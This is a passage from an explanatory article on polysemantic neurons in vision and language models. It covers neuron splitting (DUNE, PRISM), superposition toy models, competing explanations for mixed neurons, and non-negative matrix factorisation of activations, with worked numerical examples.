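In ResNet-50, this separated the lipstick from the boars and, in another neuron, printed letters from orcas. Dreyer and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP and found that the images within each cluster were more alike than when they clustered by the activations of the whole layer. Those activations reflect everything in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, they can separate photographs with boats from those with airplanes, though neither affects the neuron's response.

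*PURE* reports that most of the layer's 2,048 neurons looked fairly monosemantic, while a few hundred improved considerably when split in two. Some neurons had three meanings, which two clusters cannot separate properly. CLIP is also an imperfect test of how many meanings a neuron has. For example, neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups and so would count two meanings.

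The fact that a neuron has different inputs does not prove that its meanings are unrelated. The dog-head neurons in InceptionV1 also have two separate sources of input, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Splitting such a neuron by its inputs would probably give two clean clusters, although the neuron has only one meaning by the standard of Olah and colleagues.

### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

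Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn the clusters into actual parts of the network, which they call subunits:

1. Collect the patches on which the neuron is most active.
2. For each patch, multiply the activation of every neuron in the layer below by its weight. This gives a list of contributions, which they scale to length one so that only the proportions matter.
3. Cluster the lists with a method that finds the number of clusters itself and can leave ambiguous patches out.
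4. Make one subunit for each cluster. If a lower neuron contributes clearly more to some clusters than to the rest, divide its weight among those subunits only. Otherwise divide it equally among all of them.
5. Add up the subunits to recover the original neuron.

Suppose a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, with weights of 2 from a fur neuron, 3 from a metal neuron and 1 from a neuron for rounded shapes. The dog subunit gets the weights (2, 0, ½) and the car subunit gets (0, 3, ½). On a patch with activations (5, 0, 2), the dog subunit's weighted sum is 11 and the car subunit's is 1. Together they make 12, the same as the original neuron's 2·5 + 3·0 + 1·2.

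The main test used DINOv2, a vision transformer, with eight times as many subunits as there had been neurons. Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features (a later section describes them). They measured how similar the top images for each unit were, and how well a single label predicted its activations over the whole set of images:

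| Units | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one label | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

When three AI models judged the top images instead, DUNE came second to a form of matrix factorisation that reduced accuracy to 78.3%.

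Any division of the weights, even a random one, adds up to the original neuron, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the subunits are meaningful. The evidence for that is in the other two columns. The prediction score is the more informative of the two because it covers weak activations as well as the strongest. DUNE scores much better on it than the original neurons, but only slightly better than the best sparse autoencoder.

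The subunits also allow finer control. Bağcı and colleagues asked a model that writes captions for photographs whether a picture contained a particular object, such as a cake, and suppressed the subunits that contributed most to a "yes". At several levels of removal, the new captions kept more of the other objects than when they suppressed whole neurons or features from the sparse autoencoders. In the unaltered network, though, later layers receive only the sum, which does not identify the subunit it came from. Splitting explains why the neuron became active, but later layers still need other neurons to distinguish a dog from a car.

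Dreyer and colleagues had to choose the number of clusters in advance. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) let the data determine this number for each neuron. Their method does not depend on rules specific to one type of network, so they can compare polysemanticity in convolutional networks and transformers.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

In language models, researchers have mostly tried to describe a neuron's separate meanings without decomposing the neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 passages spread evenly over the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. It tests this method on three layers in each of four language models. Using the whole top 1% makes a dominant meaning less likely to hide the others, as can happen with a list of ten examples. But the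 method produces five descriptions even for a neuron with a single meaning, so one has to compare them before concluding that the neuron is polysemantic.

*NeuronScope* (2026) criticizes most methods for generating a neuron's description in one attempt. It instead uses several AI agents to revise the description repeatedly, checking it against the neuron's real activations. This can correct a description that sounds right but predicts the activations badly.

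### Concepts that remain in pieces

All these methods start from one neuron at a time, so they can separate its meanings but cannot by themselves recover a concept that is spread over many neurons. In the three-neuron code for cats, cars and trees, each neuron is active for two of the three concepts. Splitting every neuron perfectly would give six subunits with a single meaning each, two for each concept. To find everything the layer represents about cats, we would still have to work out which subunits belong together.

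Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits from different neurons may represent the same concept. They suggest removing subunits that are strongly correlated with others, but the remaining subunits would no longer add up exactly to the original neurons.

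## Explanations for mixed neurons

Splitting a neuron by its inputs can show that it has two meanings, but not why both are in one neuron. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Other explanations don't depend on a shortage of neurons, and some researchers argued in 2026 that many of these neurons only look mixed.

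### A network with too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input is a list x of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i in the compressed space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each of these directions, so the model uses the same weights to compress the features and to reconstruct them. The bias b adds a constant to each result before the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

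The data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

added up over all inputs and features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In one experiment, the network had to compress 20 features into five numbers, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before.

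When the features were active all the time, the network kept the five most important ones, gave them perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. A version without the ReLU did this no matter how sparse the features were. With the ReLU, the network kept more features as they became sparser. The less important ones overlapped first, initially in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the most important ones overlapped last. Elhage and colleagues found similar results with 80 features and 20 numbers.

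### Five features in two dimensions

Their smallest example has five features and only two dimensions. The network keeps only two of the features when they are dense, but when they are sparse enough it keeps all five and arranges them like the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours.

Call the features A to E, in order around the pentagon, and give each direction a length of one. When only A is active, at strength 1, the reading for any other feature is the cosine of the angle between them. That is 0.309 for A's neighbours, B and E, and −0.809 for C and D. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.309 removes the leak to the neighbours:

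| Active features | Stage | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before the bias | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| A | Output | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | Before the bias | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| A and B | Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | Before the bias | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and C | Output | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

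The bias lowers the reading for A alone from 1 to 0.691. Making every direction about 20% longer, with a larger bias to match, would restore the full reading. But a feature active alone at a strength below 0.309 would still disappear.

Neighbouring features such as A and B can be active together without harm. When A and C, which are 144 degrees apart, are active together, both vanish and B appears in their place, even though B was inactive. Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way.

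This matters more when features coincide more often. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, only 2% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, so the network can represent three extra features and make only occasional mistakes. If each is active half the time, 84% of those inputs contain more than one, and the network would do better to represent only two features and read them correctly.

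### When overlap produces mixed neurons

The two numbers in the pentagon example are not neurons in the sense that matters here, because no nonlinearity acts on them separately. If we rotated the pentagon by any angle, WᵀW and every output would stay the same, but each axis would carry a different mixture of the five features. The particular mixture on an axis is therefore the result of an arbitrary orientation. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis.

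In a layer with such neurons, superposition forces some features to share a neuron. If 500 neurons represent 501 features, at least two features must put weight on the same neuron. But the features that share it may be related, and sharing does not prove that there are more features than neurons. In the three-neuron code for cats, cars and trees, every neuron is mixed although there are only three features.

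The distinction is especially important for transformers. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, and all 36,864 neurons write to a residual stream of only 768 numbers. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the stream to compress features much as the toy model does, but doesn't expect the neurons to do so. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also points to a method for breaking a network's weights into separate components, which found fewer active components than neurons. If Linsefors is right, a language model could rely heavily on superposition in its residual stream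 and still have neurons that each do one thing.

### Evidence of superposition in trained networks

A common way to look for superposition has been to count the neurons needed to recognise a concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes on the neurons of several language models. A k-sparse probe predicts whether a concept is present from a weighted sum of just k neurons. If one neuron is enough, it may be a neuron for that concept, but if the probe needs several, the concept is spread over them. They found many polysemantic neurons, and small groups of neurons from which a probe could recover a concept cleanly. The early layers relied on such groups, while some neurons in the middle layers seemed to be dedicated to one concept.

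This fits superposition, but a network can give the same result without it. The three-neuron code described earlier has as many neurons as features. If a patch is equally likely to contain a cat, a car, a tree or nothing, the best rule based on one neuron identifies cats with 75% accuracy, no better than always answering "no cat". The activations of the first two neurons sum to 2 for a cat and at most 1 for anything else, so a 2-sparse probe is always right. Accuracy jumps because the code is distributed.

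To show that a network uses superposition, researchers have to count its features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) came closer to showing this in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where they used a sparse autoencoder to extract more interpretable features from a one-layer language model than the model had neurons. But researchers choose the size of the autoencoder, so the number of features it returns is not an independent count of what the network represents. A larger autoencoder might split one feature for cars into ten for different kinds of car.

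The leaks in the pentagon suggest that if features have to share dimensions, some connections between them should be side effects with no useful function. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, recall that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku joined features that were never active together in millions of words and word fragments. They suspected interference but had no further evidence, so they trained a one-layer transformer in which they could score each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps. Connections that reliably do harm would be hard to explain if each feature had its own dimension.

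The toy model also implies that frequent and important features should share neurons the least. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that account for a whole layer's contribution to a prediction. They found such a group for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Some groups handled frequent tasks that need exact answers, such as choosing a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues speculate that keeping these tasks in a few neurons reduces interference from other functions, but they did not test this. The search may have missed relevant groups on the remaining prompts, so those prompts are not evidence of superposition.

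### Features that fit but do not line up with neurons

A layer could have enough dimensions for all its features and still have mixed neurons, if the features lie along perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons. The rotated code for dogs and cars is an example. If this explains a layer's mixed neurons, some rotation should separate every feature from the rest, and the layer should have no more features than neurons.

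Some evidence for this comes from *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, which compares AlexNet's neurons with principal components, a set of perpendicular directions chosen so that the first few capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible. Explanations based on the principal components were more complete and easier to interpret. In language models, de Varda and colleagues found a rotation of the residual stream whose axes matched properties of language far better than the original axes did.

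Both results show that some rotated directions are better than the original axes, but not that a rotation can separate every feature, which this explanation requires. A principal component can be a mixture, and when there are more features than dimensions, any rotation leaves some features mixed. Random rotations also made neurons in AlexNet match fewer concepts, so misalignment cannot fully explain mixed neurons even there.

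### Nonlinear and compositional codes

The superposition and misalignment explanations both depend on features being directions. A stronger activation along a direction then means more of the same feature, and two features together produce the sum of their patterns. In a nonlinear code, the same direction might stand for one concept when activation along it is weak and another when it is strong. A neuron in such a code would look mixed, and no weighted sum of neurons would separate its meanings.

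*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that language models can process directions in this way. Hewitt used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations to change what it writes. One trained vector steered the model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, including writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

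Hewitt trained the vectors to behave like this, so the experiments show how a model can respond to unusual activations, not how it normally represents concepts. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a clear reason to regard vectors found by other methods as more natural. Training has also produced nonlinear codes without being designed to. Hewitt cites recurrent networks that learned an "onion-like" code for position when trained on a repetition task. Language models represent the days of the week on a ring, but a weighted sum can still identify the day.

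Neuron 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B was more active for the business side of technology than for microprocessors. It might be part of a nonlinear code, or it might just respond in different degrees to related subjects, which would produce much the same pattern. One could test this by raising the neuron's activation on a story about microprocessors and checking whether the model starts to treat the story as one about business.

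A simpler possible explanation is a compositional code, in which a network represents an object as a combination of properties. It could represent a fire engine as something red, with wheels and a ladder, and a tomato as something red, round and edible. The neuron for red would then be active for both. Anyone who compared its activity with a list that included objects but not colours would call it polysemantic. The formula for neuron 102 similarly listed cradles, buses and fire escapes instead of vertical rails. If the code is compositional, the neuron for red should also respond to red things missing from the list.

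### Accidents of initialisation

Networks start training with random weights, so a neuron may happen to respond slightly to both cats and cars before it has learned anything. Training can strengthen both responses, especially if cats and cars rarely appear together and the overlap does little harm. The result is called incidental polysemanticity. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues (2025) showing that mixed neurons can arise even without a shortage of neurons.

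A calculation shows why spare neurons don't prevent such accidents. Suppose that each of n features settles on one of m neurons at random. The expected number of pairs of features that share a neuron is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2m.

If each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will share a neuron on average, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused. With 10,000 neurons, the chance that at least two features share a neuron is still about 39%.

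If accidents are the main cause, the pairings should change when the network is retrained from different random weights. Brown and colleagues found that separately trained networks were far from a one-to-one match, but superposition could explain this equally well. When features have to overlap, there may be many equally good ways to arrange them, and each network may learn a different one. Unused neurons would be better evidence of an accident, because a network with too few neurons for its features would have used them.

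### One word with two meanings

In language models, a neuron may look mixed because the same word has more than one meaning. A neuron that is active on "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers appears to combine finance with geography, but it may only detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this with 407 words that have at least two clearly different meanings, comparing neuron activations for pairs of sentences:

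| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" and "bank", both about loans | "bank" for loans and "bank" of a river |
| **Different word** | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and an unrelated word |

In all nine models they tested, sharing a word produced more similar activations than sharing a meaning. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. To compare models and layers, they divided this difference by the difference between the two extreme cases:

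R = (same word only − same meaning only) ÷ (same word and meaning − neither).

A positive R means the word contributes more than the meaning. Llama-2-70B had an R of 0.45. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, as one would expect if the model gradually computes which meaning applies.

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect does not simply come from the model's input, where every occurrence of a word starts out as the same list of numbers. By their own criterion, R should then be higher among the neurons than in those lists. But R was between 0.71 and 0.88 for the lists, which is higher than most of the values they report for neurons. The figures fit better with an effect that starts at the input and fades.

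It is also unclear how many mixed neurons this explains. In their data, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that made a neuron look polysemantic shared a word, but they had deliberately chosen words with several meanings. When they corrected the scores of GPT-2's neurons for responses to words, only 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one middle layer changed category, and 10.4% on average across all layers. They regard these figures as lower bounds because they corrected for only the 50 clearest detectors of each word. Even so, most of the flagged neurons need another explanation.

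Replacing a word with one of similar meaning would help show whether a neuron detects the word itself or combines its meanings. If "lender" replaces "bank", a neuron that detects the word "bank" should become inactive, while one that combines finance with rivers should stay active. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, since between 18 and 36% of their active features also failed to distinguish two meanings of a word.

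### Recursive generalisation

The broadest challenge to superposition comes from Cammarata, one of the researchers who first described neuron 55. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and his colleagues had misread the early evidence. In his view, most apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its response during training from one pattern to a related one, and from there to another. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The first and last patterns look unrelated, but "diy" contains "iy" and is short for "do it yourself".

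Cammarata's new, simpler account is that neuron 55 detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the jets of water from a fireboat raise its activity, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. Cammarata looked at what suppresses the neuron as well as what activates it, and kept the synthesised images closer to the activations that real photographs produce. The whiskers and fur in the older images would then be by-products of a training set full of cats and dogs. This is plausible because Geirhos and colleagues found that most of InceptionV1 processes synthesised images quite differently from photographs.

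Olah and colleagues also reported a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and presented this as an example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neurons recover the car feature from that combination. According to 高, his experiments suggest that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which would make them useful for both dogs and cars.

He also doubts that InceptionV1 had too few neurons. He found that 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. If that judgement is right, the mixtures in the original layer came more from how well the network learned than from how many neurons it had. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job,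 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. That could be one broad job or several narrow ones. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the numbers as rough. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

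A more serious problem is that enough intermediate steps can connect almost any two things. If every chain of steps counts as generalisation, no neuron could refute the theory. The theory becomes testable if one predicts the steps, or follows the neuron through training to see whether those steps occurred. Cammarata reports that the pattern held in every case where he watched neurons develop. To test the new label for neuron 55, one could draw V shapes on plain backgrounds and collect photographs of cats and cars without a visible V. If the drawings do not activate the neuron, or the photographs still activate it strongly, that label is wrong too.

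Later work on language models supports part of the proposal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron adds the name "John" in two very different contexts, text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and text about who wrote the Gospel of John. A neuron's output always lies along one line in the residual stream, so a neuron that served two unrelated features should often add both at once. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-wrote, still describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic".

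### What happens when the number of neurons changes

Retraining a network with more or fewer neurons can separate several of these explanations, though most need a second test as well:

| Explanation | Expected with many more neurons | A more specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Unrelated concepts stop sharing neurons | Activate two features together and look for a false third one |
| Misaligned directions | Mixtures can remain | Look for a rotation that separates all the features at once |
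| Nonlinear code | No clear prediction | Strengthen one pattern and see whether the network acts on a different concept |
| Accident of initialisation | Mixtures become rarer but survive alongside unused neurons | Retrain from other random weights and compare the pairings |
| Shared word or property | Mixtures can remain | Remove the shared word or property and keep everything else |
| Recursive generalisation | Broad neurons divide into more specific ones | Follow the neuron through training |

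Cammarata trained versions of his improved InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the larger ones different neurons covered specific kinds. He did not find neurons in the small networks that combined cars with unrelated things, although superposition would lead one to expect them. In a more extreme experiment, he cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still interpretable but broader than the originals. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

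The early-layer result is weaker evidence against superposition than it may seem. Almost every photograph contains curves and edges, so these features are not sparse. When features are dense, the toy model also keeps a few important ones without overlap. The whole-network experiment is more relevant because it includes rarer things, such as particular kinds of car. A stricter test would shrink a late layer whose features seldom occur together, then check whether people who don't know the theory also think the concepts that share a neuron are related.

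## Groups of neurons that account for each patch of an image

To recover a concept that is spread over several neurons, researchers have to study those neurons together. They can start from a labelled concept and find the neurons that jointly predict it, or start from the activations, without labels, and look for neurons that tend to be active in the same parts of an image.

### How many neurons a concept needs

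Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, started from labels. They used the Broden images from network dissection, with 682 concepts labelled pixel by pixel, and mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each neuron k they kept dissection's threshold Tₖ, which only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed. Then they learned a weight wₖ for every neuron in the layer, and marked a position as part of the concept if

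Σ wₖ · [aₖ > Tₖ] > 0,

where the bracket is 1 when the activation aₖ exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. They chose the weights and the best single neuron on one set of images, and compared their IoU on another.

In principle, a combination can always do at least as well as the best neuron in it, so how much better it does matters more than whether it does better. In networks trained with labels, combinations scored two to four times as high on average as the best single neuron. In networks trained without labels, for example by tracking objects in videos, they scored five to six times as high, which suggests that those networks spread concepts over more neurons. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons, the scores stopped improving at about 8 neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

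Some of the gap may come from the threshold, since 16 neurons together can mark up to 8% of all positions while one neuron marks 0.5%, which helps with anything large. The IoU formula also covers only images that contain the concept, so a combination's score doesn't drop when it marks "dog" in pictures without dogs.

A second task avoids both problems. Fong and Vedaldi averaged each neuron's activations over the whole image, without a threshold, and used them to predict whether the concept was present, with equal weight on images with and without it. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron for 88.1% of concepts. Most kinds of concept needed about 50 neurons, though scenes needed about 15. The exceptions are not good evidence for single-neuron concepts either, because 103 of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse had at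 most 20 training images, too few to fit the weights reliably.

The groups overlap. One neuron in the last convolutional layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it helps identify all three. The lists of weights for "dog" and "cat" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 would mean they were proportional.

These results show that the information about a concept is usually spread over several neurons, but they don't show that the network combines those neurons with the same weights. The method also finds only concepts that somebody has labelled. It describes a concept across a whole dataset, rather than what the network detected in a particular photograph.

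### Factorising one image

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues grouped neurons without labels, separately for each image. They flattened the block of activations into a table A, with one row for each patch and one column for each neuron. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then approximates this table by a product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ.

Each column of D is a factor, which lists how strongly each neuron contributes to it. Each row of Z gives the strength of every factor at one patch. The procedure fills both tables with non-negative numbers, chosen to make the squared error as small as it can. For a layer with 196 patches and 512 neurons, six factors replace 100,352 activations with 4,248 numbers.

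Suppose an image has four patches, and the layer has three neurons:

| Patch | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Strength of "dog" | Strength of "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2: dog on grass | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3: grass | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4: sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factors are (2, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1, 2) for "grass", and they reproduce the table exactly. In patch 2, for instance, (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 2). Neuron 2 is equally active for a dog and for grass, so its activation alone cannot distinguish them. The factorisation uses the other neurons' activations to divide neuron 2's activation of 2 in patch 2 into 1 for the dog and 1 for the grass. A person has to name the factors after looking at where each one is strong.

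As with the cat pattern in the three-neuron code, the dog factor cannot also serve as the weights for detecting a dog. With (2, 1, 0) as weights, the grass patch would score 1 instead of 0, so we have to fit all the factors together to find their strengths.

The ban on negative numbers suits layers that end in a ReLU, whose activations are never negative. It also excludes descriptions in which factors cancel each other. If we allowed negative strengths and weights, the factors (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) would fit the table just as well. The first would mean roughly "something is here" and the second "more dog than grass". Grass would then be the first minus the second. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledge that non-negative factors represent the activations less efficiently, but in their experience these factors are more independent and easier to interpret.

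### Three meanings of "responsible"

So far the factors only describe what is in the layer. To find out which of them led the network to answer "dog", we also need to know how the score for "dog" depends on the activations. Suppose the gradient of this score is (0.5, 0, −0.25) at every patch. Then raising the activation of neuron 1 by a small amount at one patch raises the score by about half that amount. Doing the same to neuron 2 has almost no effect, and doing it to neuron 3 lowers the score by about a quarter of that amount.

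One unit of the dog factor contributes 2·0.5 + 1·0 + 0·(−0.25) = 1, and one unit of the grass factor contributes −0.5. Multiplying by the strengths gives each factor's share at each patch:

| Patch | Dog | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: dog | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2: dog on grass | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3: grass | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4: sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole image | +2 | −1 | +1 |

An attribution for whole patches would give only the last column, and the +0.5 for the second patch would not show that the dog and the grass have opposite effects there.

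We found these factors by describing the activations and calculated their effects afterwards. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that one can instead choose the factors to suit the question, by factorising a different table:

| Question | Table to factorise | Rows in the example |
|---|---|---|
| What did the layer detect? | Activations | (2, 1, 0), (2, 2, 2), (0, 1, 2), (0, 0, 0) |
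| What would change the score? | Gradient | (0.5, 0, −0.25) for all four patches |
| What caused the score? | Attributions: each activation times its gradient | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, −0.5), (0, 0, −0.5), (0, 0, 0) |

The last two questions have different answers for the sky patch. Nothing there contributed to the score, but the score would rise if neuron 1 became active there. Neuron 2 is part of both factors in the first table but is absent from the other two tables because the score does not depend on it.

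The gradient and the attributions contain negative numbers, which NMF cannot handle. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, solved this by putting the positive and negative parts of the attributions in separate rows. In the example, this leaves two factors, neuron 1 alone and neuron 3 alone. Hilton and colleagues found something similar in a real network they trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin. Most factors were close to single neurons, whether they factorised activations or attributions. When they used only a few factors, attributions usually gave more useful ones, because activations also reflect things that don't affect the output.

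#### Why the attributions are approximate

Multiplying an activation by its gradient assumes that the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero. Suppose a score equals ReLU(x − 1), where x is an activation with a value of 2. The gradient is 1, so the attribution is 2. But the score is only 1, and setting the activation to zero would lower it by 1.

Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from zero to the actual activations. For a list of activations a and an output F, the attributions are

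a × (average of ∇F(αa) as α goes from 0 to 1),

multiplied neuron by neuron. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so its average is ½ and the attribution is 1. Over all neurons and patches, these attributions add up exactly to F(a) − F(0). How they divide that total among the neurons still depends on the path. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used the simpler product and considered it reliable between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear.

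Attributions can also have surprising signs when two things usually occur together. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a network that should become 2% more confident when an image shows the end of a level, which always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and its predictions would be about the same.

A more direct test is to remove a factor. Hilton and colleagues changed the weights after one layer so that the network could no longer use the saw factor's direction. The share of levels it failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from enemies hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the network uses this factor to avoid saws. But when they made saws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.2% of levels because of them. Removing the factor had only about 39% of the effect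 of hiding the saws, so the network must also detect them in other ways.

### What the factorisation leaves open

The researcher chooses the number of factors. With a single factor, the best fit to the example is (1, 1, 1), with strengths of 1, 2, 1 and 0. This captures 82% of the squared activations, but the factor merges the dog with the grass. It also gives the right total contribution to the score, +1, but assigns +0.25 to the grass patch, whose real contribution is −0.5. Three factors could fit the example perfectly with one factor for each neuron, but then the neurons would not be grouped at all.

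With real images, even a reasonable number of factors loses some information, and a small error in the activations can cause a large error in the output. If the score is very sensitive to a neuron that is only slightly active, the factorisation can leave out that neuron with little error in the activations, yet miss an important cause of the score. Hilton and colleagues therefore displayed the attribution that their factors did not cover as an extra "residual" factor. This residual was often large in unusual frames, such as one in which the network mistook the player's own character for a saw.

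The factors are also specific to one image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that the same groups would not work well on another photograph. The third factor in one image is unrelated to the third factor in the next, so a researcher comparing the images has to match the factors by hand.

#### Several answers to the same problem

Even with the number of factors fixed, the solution may not be unique. Remove the first patch from the example, so that the dog appears only on grass. The factors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) still fit exactly, but so do (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2), because (2, 2, 2) is just twice (1, 1, 1). In fact, for any t between 0 and 1, the factor (2, 1 + t, 2t) fits together with grass, since

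(2, 2, 2) = (2, 1 + t, 2t) + (1 − t) · (0, 1, 2).

As t increases, the "dog" factor includes more of the grass around the dog, and the attributions change too. The two factors contribute +1 and −1 to the score with (2, 1, 0), but +0.5 and −0.5 with (1, 1, 1). We can't determine from the activations which is right.

The same thing happens whenever one factor appears only where another does. We can then add a little of the second factor to the first and reduce the strength of the second to compensate.

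In the full example, the first patch prevents this. The dog and the grass each have a patch to themselves, and each also has a neuron that the other does not use, so only one solution fits, apart from the order and scale of the factors. Mathematicians call such a condition separability. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea to satellite-style imaging of materials, where it means that every material has at least one pixel containing nothing else. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most datasets do not meet the condition for both tables, although a weaker condition can also guarantee a single solution.

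A practical check is to repeat the factorisation from several starting points. If a factor changes a lot while the error stays the same, we should not conclude much from its exact make-up. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because a procedure may keep finding the same one of several equally good solutions.

### CRAFT and factors shared between images

One way to make factors comparable is to fit them to many images at once. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, did this for one class at a time:

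1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut random crops from them, enlarge each crop to full size and run it through the network. Average each neuron's activations over the crop, so that every crop becomes one row of A.
3. Factorise A into Z and D. The columns of D form a dictionary of factors for the class.
4. For a new image, keep D fixed and find only the strengths Z, again without negative numbers.

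The last step is easier than the full factorisation because D is fixed, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one. When both tables can vary, the search may end at such a solution even though a better one exists. A shared dictionary also makes it more likely that some crop shows a dog without grass, which helps to separate the two.

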